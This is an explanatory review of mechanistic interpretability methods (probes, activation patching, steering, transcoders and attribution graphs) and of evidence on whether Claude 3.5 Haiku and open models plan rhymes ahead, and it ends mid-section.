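# Humanlike Mechanisms Inside Language Models: The Cases and How Far They Generalize

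## What counts as a humanlike mechanism, and how researchers look for one

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and its output often reads as though a person wrote it. Readers can't tell from the output alone whether the model produced it the way a person would. For example, a model could complete a rhyming couplet by choosing the rhyme word before starting the line, as a poet might, or by a process no person would use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers neural networks, try to find out which by examining the activity inside a model while it runs. A *humanlike mechanism* is an internal process that resembles the way a person does the task, either in the intermediate content it uses or in the steps it takes.

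A common view is that language models have no humanlike mechanisms and work in alien ways. The argument is that training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text by any method that works, so there is little reason to expect its methods to match human ones. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that shows non-experts the inside of a model, states a version of this view in passing when it says that fluent text invites people to see retrieval, reasoning or thinking "when the process is none of these". Some behaviour fits this view. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary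 text. A person who counts one by one has no such trouble with 29. The best-known evidence from inside a model is the circuit for two-digit addition, which looks quite unlike the method children learn at school.

But GPT-4 also made some very human errors. Ku and colleagues report that when it was asked for the probabilities of related events, its answers broke the rules of probability in much the way people's do. An error people wouldn't make can count against a humanlike process, but a humanlike answer is weak evidence for one, because many different procedures give the same answers.

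### Three grades of resemblance

Anna, Ben and Carla each add 48 and 27 and get 75, but they use different methods. Anna works in columns from the right. She adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 2 and 1 to get 7. Ben rounds 48 up to 50, adds 27 to get 77, and subtracts 2. Carla works from the left. She adds 40 and 20 to get 60, adds 8 and 7 to get 15, and then adds the two results.

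All three people give the *same output*. Anna and Carla also share some *intermediate content*, since both get a 15 on the way to the answer, though neither says it aloud. Ben never gets a 15. Only someone else who adds columns from the right and carries would share Anna's *algorithm*, meaning the same steps, depending on one another in the same way.

As the example shows, intermediate content is a matter of degree, and whether two algorithms count as the same depends on how finely the steps are described. Anna and Carla both add tens and ones separately and then combine them, but a more detailed description would distinguish their methods because Carla never carries. Much of the disagreement over whether a model does something "the way people do" is probably about how detailed the description should be.

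Cognitive scientists already describe much of this using three levels that David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, proposed in 1982 for studying any information-processing system. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry them out. Ku and colleagues illustrate the levels with bird flight, where aerodynamics sets the problem, flapping and soaring are different algorithms, and muscle, bone and feather are the implementation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, also takes from Marr the point that several algorithms can achieve the same goal.

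Producing the same output as people is a likeness at Marr's computational level. Having the same intermediate content and using the same algorithm are both likenesses at his algorithmic level, which covers representations and procedures. The two are worth separating because the evidence for them differs greatly in strength. Likeness at the implementation level is not at issue, because a model runs on chips and a mechanism can be humanlike without being brainlike. Ku and colleagues note that neural networks blur the border between the algorithmic and implementation levels, since the procedure exists only in the weighted connections.

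The claim that a language model "only predicts the next word" is at the computational level. It describes the problem the model is trained to solve but doesn't specify the algorithm the model uses to solve it.

### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Lincroft and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer reads from the vector and adds something to it. The running vector at a token's position is called the *residual stream*.

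A layer has two main parts. *Attention* moves information between token positions, but only from earlier positions to later ones. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) processes the information that has accumulated at a single position. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

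A language model's architecture limits where researchers can find a humanlike mechanism. No position can draw on later ones, so the activity at a given token stays the same as the text grows. If a model has chosen a rhyme word before it begins a line, the evidence must be at a specific earlier token, from which attention can carry the information to later tokens. Layers run in sequence, so a step that uses another step's result has to happen in a later layer, unless the model writes the intermediate result out as text. A two-step inference inside a single run should therefore leave its intermediate result in the middle layers.

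### Reading the activity: probes

The simplest tool is the *probe*. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the activity at some layer, and trains a small classifier to predict a property of the input from that activity, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activity contains information about tense.

A flexible enough probe may learn the task by itself, relying little on the model's representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a control that Hewitt and Liang devised. Researchers train the probe on randomised labels, which it can only memorise, and compare its accuracy with its accuracy on the real task. Simple linear probes tend to do better in this comparison than more complex ones. Even with this control, a probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses the information,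 because researchers train the probe separately from the model. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that information can be *decodable* from a model without being *causally used*. The researchers trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any judgement. Probes for tense were still right between 78% and 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and did about as well on models trained on ordinary mixed sentences. Much of the information seems to have come from the ready-made word vectors that the models started with, since accuracy fell to between 60% and 63% when the starting vectors were random. These were small networks of a kind older than the transformer, but the logical point still applies.

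The gap is especially awkward for claims about planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its tokens far ahead, even though the task requires no planning.

The *logit lens* applies the model's own final step to an intermediate layer's vector and lists the tokens closest to it, so it needs no trained classifier. The list is easy to read, but Lincroft and colleagues warn that a token near the top at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never appear there as a word.

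### Changing the activity: patching and steering

To show that a model uses some part of its internal activity, a researcher has to change that part and watch the output. One way to do this is *activation patching*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one chosen piece of activity with the saved version. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that piece carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where that information is.

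The map covers only what differs between the two prompts. Had the researcher paired the English sentence with its Italian translation, the same procedure would have found where the model keeps track of the language, and nothing about landmarks. To test whether a component is *sufficient* to restore a behaviour, researchers copy its activity from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that does not. To test whether the behaviour *needs* the component, they copy in the other direction. The two tests can disagree when either of two components can do a job alone, because disrupting one then barely changes the output. A weak result therefore does not prove that a component is idle. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

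*Steering* replaces the single donor prompt with an average. The researcher collects two sets of prompts, A and B, that differ in one respect, takes the mean activity for each set at the same layer and token, and subtracts:

$$v = m\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)$$

Here $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ are the mean activations and $m$ is a multiplier that sets the strength. Adding $v$ to the residual stream while the model runs should push it from A-like behaviour towards B-like behaviour. For instance, in *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick" from the average for lines that rhyme with "pain", set $m$ to 1.5, and add the result at one token only. Averaging reduces the influence of any single prompt's peculiarities. Steering also needs far more data than patching, by one to two orders of magnitude according to *Where's the Plan?*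 (2026), another study of rhyme, which uses steering as a cross-check.

Steering gives good evidence that activity at some place in a model affects the output, but showing what that activity represents takes further tests. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector that represented "expected" should have shifted the model towards whichever letter now had that meaning. Across four open models, the vectors mostly shifted the model towards the old letter. Under one reassignment, the shift towards the old letters was 3.00 on the researchers' scale, and the shift towards the intended meaning was −0.33. On a different set of questions, about whether everyday actions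 are good or bad, the vectors did follow the meaning. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes a partial safeguard, shuffling the letters while building the vector.

### Tracing the steps: transcoders and attribution graphs

With probes, patching and steering, researchers start by guessing what to look for. These methods also reveal little about how one piece of content leads to another, which researchers must show to support a claim about algorithms. Individual neurons are poorly suited to tracing these links because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.

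A *transcoder* is an auxiliary network that researchers train to imitate an MLP using units that are easier to interpret. In the form that Hanna and Ameisen use, it works in two steps:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $h$ is the MLP's input, and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP's output. The sparse code $z$, computed between them, is a very long list of *features*, nearly all of them zero on any given input. The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned, and $f$ is a simple function that switches features on or off. Ideally each feature responds to one recognisable concept, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) lets a feature read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest CLT trained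 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

With the MLPs rewritten this way, researchers can draw an *attribution graph* for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the candidate outputs. Its arrows show how much one node contributed to another. Software then prunes the graph, because even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows.

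The features reproduce the model's activity imperfectly, and the graph represents the part they miss as *error nodes*. These feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one. For the Haiku transcoder, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, which is not small.

The graphs also treat attention as given, because researchers freeze the attention patterns at the values they took on that prompt to make the arrows add up exactly. An arrow can then show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give an example of this failure. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answered B, and the graph traced this to a feature that marks text after "(b)". The graph didn't show how the model picked out 1945 as correct, because that work ran through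 attention.

Comparing algorithms is difficult because the number of steps researchers count depends partly on the tool they use. On an analogy about Copenhagen, a set of ordinary one-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into a single early stage, which made the diagram much easier to read.

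For these reasons, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) treat the graphs as hypotheses in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion study that applies the method to Haiku. They test them by suppressing or boosting features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the methods paper, the influence of one feature on another in the graph agreed fairly well with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect). Predictions got worse as the number of layers between the change and its effect increased. Researchers can learn more from attribution graphs than from any of the other tools, but the graphs also rest on more assumptions.

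### Four questions for every case

*Is the content there?* A probe with proper controls can answer this, as can a feature whose label holds up on fresh examples.

Showing that a model uses a mechanism requires an intervention, preferably one with a specific prediction. Almost any damage to a model will change its output somehow, so the evidence is much more persuasive if replacing one piece of content with another produces exactly the answer that the new content implies.

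*Is the procedure humanlike?* To answer this, researchers need evidence about the order of the steps and what each step depends on, at a stated level of detail. They need it for people as well as models, and people's procedures are also hard to observe. Psychologists infer them from clues such as timing. Ku and colleagues cite a classic finding that people confirm "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary can fly", which suggests that the second fact takes an extra step, from canary to bird. A model may well pass the test of intermediate content but fail this one, or the evidence may be inconclusive.

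A patching result is evidence about the kind of prompts the researchers used, and an attribution graph is evidence about a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One clear example proves that a mechanism exists in one model. Showing that models usually do the task that way requires evidence from other prompts, other models, and researchers using different tools.

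## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme with the first and also make sense. A model that writes one token at a time could write the line with no ending in mind and look for a rhyme only at the last word, which Lindsey and colleagues call *improvisation*. Or it could choose a rhyme word first and write the line to end on it, which they call *planning*. Improvisation is riskier because the model may reach the last word and find that few sensible endings rhyme, as when the first line ends in "grab it" and the second begins "He chewed it slowly in the".

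Lindsey and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, and expected to find that it improvised. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, says that the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". If Haiku improvised, the circuit behind the last word should have two parallel paths, one promoting words that make sense and the other promoting words that rhyme, and the model would choose a word that both paths supported. The finding that Haiku does plan ahead is a little more persuasive because the researchers expected the opposite, although they didn't preregister their hypotheses, so the only evidence of that expectation is their own account.

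### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

The prompt consisted of the heading "A rhyming couplet:", the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. Taking the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued:

*His hunger was like a starving rabbit*

Lindsey and colleagues then computed an attribution graph for the word "rabbit". They found an important part of the circuit at the newline token, the line break before the second line.

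Features active at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for the rhyme sound, which the researchers labelled "eet/it/et". These activate features at the newline for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". At the last token before the rhyme, the candidate features feed into a group of "say rabbit" features, which raise the probability of "rabbit" as the next word. The full circuit also has features for earlier sounds in the candidates, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" and "habit" share with "grab". This may be why both candidates rhyme with "grab it" over two syllables, although a rhyme on "it" alone would have been enough.

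Some of the circuit is harder to interpret. One feature in a late layer makes "rabbit" less likely just when Haiku is about to write it, while making the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues found similar features on other prompts and suspect, but are not sure, that these features regulate the model's confidence.

The candidate features aren't specific to poetry or planning. A "green" feature that played the same role in a different poem, and was used in a later test, also responds to the word "green" in many other contexts, including when it is misspelled. This supports the labels, because if a feature that normally responds to a word is active before the word has appeared, the simplest reading is that the model is representing that word.

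The location makes sense because the newline is the last token before the second line, and every token in that line can read from it. Haiku also uses such tokens for other purposes. For example, Lindsey and colleagues often found "harmful request" features active on the newlines after a user's message. Activity at a line break is therefore weak evidence of planning by itself. Finding "rabbit" there is also weak evidence until an intervention shows that Haiku uses it.

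### Changing the planned word

A *planning site* is a token position at which changing the model's activity changes a word produced several tokens later. To test whether the newline is one, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features there for planned words and rhyme sounds, injected features for other words and sounds, and measured the probability of the last word. They had fixed their feature labels and groupings before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

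The words Haiku writes are better evidence in these tests than the activity of its other features. When researchers change a feature of a cross-layer transcoder, they hold the changed values fixed up to a chosen layer. Any effect on features before that layer will necessarily match the graph, so a match there doesn't test the graph. The model's output comes after all the layers, and Lindsey and colleagues treat it as the most important check.

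When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit". They hadn't supplied this word; it was the other candidate already active at the newline. They consider this a sign of planning because Haiku seems to have been considering alternatives as well as predicting its own next words. But a model that improvised, looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, could well choose "habit" too if "rabbit" were suppressed.

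Injecting "green" is a stronger test. The researchers suppressed both candidates and activated the "green" feature at the newline. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", and a line about a carrot gives no other reason to use it, so a model that picked its last word to fit the rhyme should have ended the line differently. According to Anthropic, Haiku wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". It seems that the rhyme mattered when Haiku was forming candidates at the newline, and that the rest of the line then followed whichever candidate was present. Haiku might still check the rhyme at the end of the line, but if so, the injection overrode the check.

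Lindsey and colleagues then tried the same intervention at each token in turn, and it changed the last word only at the newline. This rules out the possibility that injecting "green" strongly anywhere in the text makes the model more likely to write "green". Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features at other tokens was unlikely to have much effect, because those features are active only at the newline. But the researchers could inject "green" at any token, and the intervention still worked only at the newline.

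*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) separates three claims within this result: the intervention works at a single position; that position is the newline, well before the rhyme; and features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The first claim alone would be compatible with improvisation, because an intervention that worked only at the token just before the rhyme might be pushing the next word towards "green" with no plan involved. The case for planning therefore depends on the second and third claims, and the Haiku study has evidence for both.

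### Writing towards the rhyme

These tests show *forward planning*, in which the model forms a representation of a later word and that representation causes it to produce the word. They don't show *backward planning*, in which the model uses the later word to choose the words leading up to it, because Haiku could have represented "rabbit" from the line break onwards without using it to choose the words in the middle of the line.

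To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second attribution graph for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The same "rabbit" features were active in this graph, and they promoted a group of comparison features that usually respond just before phrases such as "like a". A comparison is useful here because it lets a line that starts with "His hunger" end sensibly with "rabbit".

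When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that "like a starving rabbit" became "a powerful habit". The new line didn't need a comparison, because hunger can itself be a habit.

Lindsey and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions but let Haiku rewrite the whole second line, with 500 samples for each intervention. Haiku restructured the line to reach an ending that matched the intervention. This is probably the best evidence in the study, because random damage is unlikely to produce a fluent sentence that leads up to a word the researchers chose.

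Nainani and colleagues turned the idea of planning into a formal test with two conditions, which a single feature must meet. The first is that the feature encodes the future word. Each feature $f$ at layer $l$ writes in some direction $W_l[f]$, and when researchers convert this direction into scores for every token in the vocabulary, the future word must be among the top few. The second condition is about cause. Researchers subtract a multiple of the feature's direction from the residual stream $h$ at an earlier token $t$,

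$$h_{l,t} \;\rightarrow\; h_{l,t} - \alpha\, W_l[f],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and let the model write the rest of the text again. The next token must change, at least one of the tokens between it and the future word must change, and the future word must disappear. A feature that encodes the word but affects the output only just before the word appears counts as improvisation. Nainani and colleagues make no ruling if the word is already in the prompt, since the model may be copying it, or if the steered text is nonsense.

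The "rabbit" features do well by this standard, although Lindsey and colleagues' work predates it and used a different kind of feature. When the researchers suppressed the features, "like", "starving" and "rabbit" all disappeared from the line. The prompt doesn't contain "rabbit", and the new line made sense. The first condition is less certain because the researchers labelled features from the texts that activate them, which isn't the same as checking which words the features promote.

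In broad terms, Haiku writes a rhyming line as a person might, by finding words that rhyme, settling on one, and writing a line that leads to it. The process is harder to describe in detail. Haiku seems to represent alternative plans by activating a separate feature for each at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that this could work for more complex plans, because a model can't have a feature for every possible plan. They presume that features can combine to represent a plan but don't know how.

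The graphs also leave out part of the procedure. Haiku has to use "rabbit" one way when it writes "like" and another way when it writes the last word, and it has to avoid writing "rabbit" too early. Some of this control probably depends on the attention patterns, which the graphs don't explain.

### The test on 25 poems

All of this evidence comes from one couplet. For a wider test, Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

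One of these poems began with the silver moon casting its gentle light. Without an injected word, Haiku ended the second line with "peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In both lines, the earlier words lead up to the injected word. Other lines are clumsier. In a poem about a bot named Claude, Haiku wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which is grammatical but doesn't make much sense.

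Jacopin objects that the study doesn't report how likely the injected words were without the intervention. The omission would be serious if the effect were small, but it matters less for a rate of 70%, since very few poems about moonlight or rain would otherwise have a line ending in "rabbit".

Haiku put the injected word, "green", at the end of the line, as if the newline held a target for the whole line. If the injection had only made Haiku favour green things, the word could have appeared anywhere in the line. In two of the much smaller open models that Jacopin tested, a word injected at the newline usually became the first word of the line.

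Lindsey and colleagues present one line as a success even though it doesn't end in the injected word. When they injected "rabbit" into a poem about rain, Haiku wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare". If lines like this count towards the 70%, the success rate for the exact word is lower. The line also suggests that the feature carries the meaning of "rabbit" and not only its spelling. If so, Haiku could plan for the idea and choose a different word for it.

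The 70% figure measures how often Haiku writes towards a word that researchers have planted, not how often it picks an ending for itself in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words, or that Haiku may not always plan.

The first explanation is plausible because the transcoder reproduces Haiku's activity imperfectly. "Rabbit" and "green" are common words, and a rarer rhyme word might not have a feature of its own. In that case, Haiku could be planning in nearly every poem without the researchers seeing it. If the second explanation is right, Haiku plans some rhymes and improvises many others. The injection test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a model that can follow a plan may not always make one.

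Activation patching could help because it doesn't use a transcoder. Jacopin describes a suitable design for open models. Researchers take two poems that are identical up to the newline except for the last word before it, which sets a different rhyme in each. They copy all of the model's activations at the newline from the first poem into the second, and check whether the second poem's next line takes the first poem's rhyme. If this worked on poems where the transcoder had found no planned word, the first explanation would be much more likely.

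### Checking the result from outside

Only Anthropic could run that test on Haiku, because the model and its transcoder are proprietary. Outside researchers can't recompute the attribution graphs or repeat the interventions. Jacopin notes that nobody outside the company has checked the token-by-token steering experiment from end to end.

The study also doesn't report how strong the steering was. An intervention can push a feature far beyond its normal range, and if the newline controlled the rhyme only under such an extreme push, researchers would learn less about how Haiku normally writes. In Jacopin's experiments, the strength that worked best ranged from 1 to 25, depending on the model, the transcoder and the rhyme. The attribution graphs don't have this problem, since the researchers computed them from Haiku's ordinary activity. But the interventions were meant to make up for the graphs'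 own weaknesses, so the missing details weaken the case as a whole.

Lindsey and colleagues show the token-by-token experiment for only one poem. The test on 25 poems makes it more likely that planned-word features generally control how Haiku's lines end, but it didn't compare positions, so it can't show that Haiku always plans at the newline. In other poems, Haiku might select a rhyme at the last word of the first line or partway through the second.

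The evidence that Haiku planned the carrot couplet is strong. Haiku represented "rabbit" before starting the line, and changing that representation changed both the ending and the words leading up to it, as expected if the model were planning. This would be hard to explain as improvisation. Lindsey and colleagues describe examples like this one as existence proofs and warn that the cases they chose to publish are a biased sample. It is still unknown whether Haiku usually writes this way, and other models may not. When Nainani and colleagues gave the same prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, it improvised a rhyme, but Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning in larger open models.

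## Attempts to find rhyme planning in other models

In 2026, researchers published four studies on whether open models, whose weights anyone can download and examine, plan rhymes the way Haiku does. The main findings seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models and call planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Hanna and Ameisen found that models with up to 14 billion parameters often carry a rhyme sound forward but seldom prepare the line for it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui tested 14 models and found only one that used the newline as Haiku does. Jacopin tested four small models and found none.

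### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it meets two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which the model represents a word more than one token ahead and that representation leads it to write the word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also leads the model to write a context that suits the word.

A model that has just read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" after "is". This meets the first condition but probably not the second. The next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so the model doesn't need to adjust that word to prepare for "Austin".

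A successful probe is not enough to meet even the first condition. Hanna and Ameisen had models continue a children's story with a sentence that introduced an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the activity at the last token of the prompt. In nearly every layer of Llama-3 8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time.

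Hanna and Ameisen used a much shorter plan to look for both conditions together. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". They collected 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which called for "an", and tested Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

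In the 14B model's attribution graph, features for accounting were active at "is". They fed into features that promote the word "accountant", which activated features that promote "an". To test this, the researchers set the features for the planned word to zero on examples the models got right. The probability of the correct article fell on the "an" examples and barely changed on the "a" examples. This asymmetry makes sense because "a" is far more common, so a model can write it by default without planning the next word. On examples the models got wrong, the researchers multiplied the features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models, which often fail the task. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

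A good part of the "accountant" features' influence on "an" seems to pass through the "say an" features, rather than coming directly from an association between the two words. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and repeated the intervention, the effects became much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but a similar explanation is harder to believe for another task, in which the model completes "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". The smaller models often wrote "there are 1 dog" instead, so they could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb.

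Maar and colleagues found a similar effect when models answered questions. When they steered a model from "whale" towards "elephant" before it began its answer, it wrote "an" more often, and the articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. In a harder test, they asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys were left when 4 out of 7 were lost. Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". So the wrong verb alone can't explain the wrong number, and the steering must have changed something about the planned answer. But this was one of their best examples. Across the test set, steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 only about 9% of the time.

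There is good evidence that fairly small models can plan a word or two ahead, but the ability is inconsistent. When Hanna and Ameisen tested the choice between "el" and "la" in Spanish, they found few features for the planned noun, and changing those features had little effect. Writing a line of verse requires planning much further ahead than any of these tasks.

### Steering at the rhyme word

For their poetry test, Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "light". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The researchers built their steering vectors from 85 of these and kept 20 for testing. They steered each model from one rhyme family towards another and had it write a second line 50 times for each test line.

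Gemma 2 9B continued a first line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered the model towards the "light" rhyme family, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. The clearest exceptions were two models that rhymed badly even without steering. Maar and colleagues report results for the layer and position that worked best in each model, so these rates show how well steering can work, not how strongly any one layer controls the rhyme.

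Ma and Rui got a similar result with activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended with "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. They copied the activity at "fear" into the run on "fright", and the model finished the couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear". When they copied activity from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the models they checked almost never produced the new rhyme.

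Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. They then steered the models by suppressing the transcoder features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosting those from another couplet. The larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, a fairly strong effect for models that often miss the rhyme without steering.

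All three teams count this as evidence that something at the end of the first line controls the rhyme, but that something may not be a plan. A model could settle on "rain" as soon as it has read "pain" and then write towards it. It could also write most of the second line before looking back at the first and picking a word that rhymes. Steering at "pain" would change the rhyme in both cases, because even a model that doesn't plan ahead uses the end of the first line to choose its rhyme.

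The layers where these interventions worked make this worry more serious. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word usually worked best in the lower layers. Ma and Rui report one successful patch for each of their five prompt pairs, and four of these are in the first three layers. The model has done little to the vector at that point, so the patch is close to swapping one word for another in the text.

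The three teams mostly steered towards a sound rather than a particular word. The sound "-ain" is in both the word that ends the first line and the word that will rhyme with it, so a representation of the sound could be a memory of the first line. "Rabbit" was better evidence in Haiku because the word appeared nowhere in the prompt. Maar and colleagues did try steering towards one word within a rhyme family. They gave two models a line that ended in "quite tight" and steered at the newline towards either "light" or "night". This changed the chance of getting the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They suspect that planning for particular words emerges in larger models, and that Haiku may be large enough to do it well.

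### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

A model that looked back for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line would not be expected to adapt the earlier words to fit that ending. Backward planning is therefore a better test of whether a model has chosen its ending in advance.

Maar and colleagues used a *regeneration test* to measure whether the rest of a line leads up to its rhyme. They took a second line that the model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed its last word. They also removed the whole first line, so that nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme, and then had the model fill in the missing word. All 23 models still chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. Lines that the models wrote under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines led to the original one, so the steering must have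 changed more than the last word.

A model doesn't have to plan the whole line to pass the test. "Bathed in a golden" strongly suggests "light", and a model could choose the rhyme quite late in the line and then write those four words. Subject matter could also help, since a first line that ends in "night" makes a second line about the dark more likely. This is less of a concern for the steered lines, because their first lines were written for a different rhyme. But a vector averaged over many lines about light and night may encode some of their subject as well as their sound.

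Hanna and Ameisen used a different test and got a mostly negative result. They had each model write two versions of the second line, one normally and one while they steered it towards a new rhyme, and cut the last word from both. Then they steered the model towards the new rhyme again and had it finish each version. If the model had prepared its steered line for the new rhyme, it should have found that rhyme more easily when finishing that line. It did about equally well with both versions.

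Steering changed the middle of the line. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line departed from the original sooner than it did when the researchers only made the model's word choice more random. But the new words didn't seem to make the new rhyme any more likely. This is why Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires a context that suits the later word, not just a different context.

They also traced how Qwen3 rhymes. Given the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14B model completed the couplet with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. About halfway through that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. These directed attention back to features marking the end of the first line. Attention then carried the rhyme sound "-ayed" into the second line, where it stayed active until the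 model wrote "laid".

The researchers tested each part of this look-back circuit:

- When they boosted the features for an approaching line end near the start of the second line, models above 0.6B produced a rhyme more than two tokens early. Some rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".
- When they suppressed the same features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time, although the test used only couplets that the models had rhymed correctly before.
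- Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line did similar damage, and the lines remained fluent.
- Diverting five attention heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming, but by less. (An attention head is one of the many parallel units that make up a layer's attention.)

The model stores the sound of the first line where it occurs and retrieves it when it needs a rhyme. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, this is forward planning with little backward planning, but it could also be described as remembering what to rhyme with. This alternative is why steering at the rhyme word is so ambiguous.

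Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect the next word only at a few positions, usually late in the line. The researchers examined four couplets at such a position, and patching only these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect.

A model that looks back halfway through a line can still prepare the line's ending. In a few of Qwen3's couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a particular word, such as "night", that were active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated these features while models continued children's stories, the stories came to include sentences like "She saw a cat in the night" or phrases like "recurring dream". The models were adapting a phrase to a chosen word, which is backward planning over two or three words. This planning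 was more common in larger models but still rare in couplets.

### Last word or newline

Information about the rhyme is more interesting to find at the newline because the newline has no sound of its own, so the information must have come from an earlier token.

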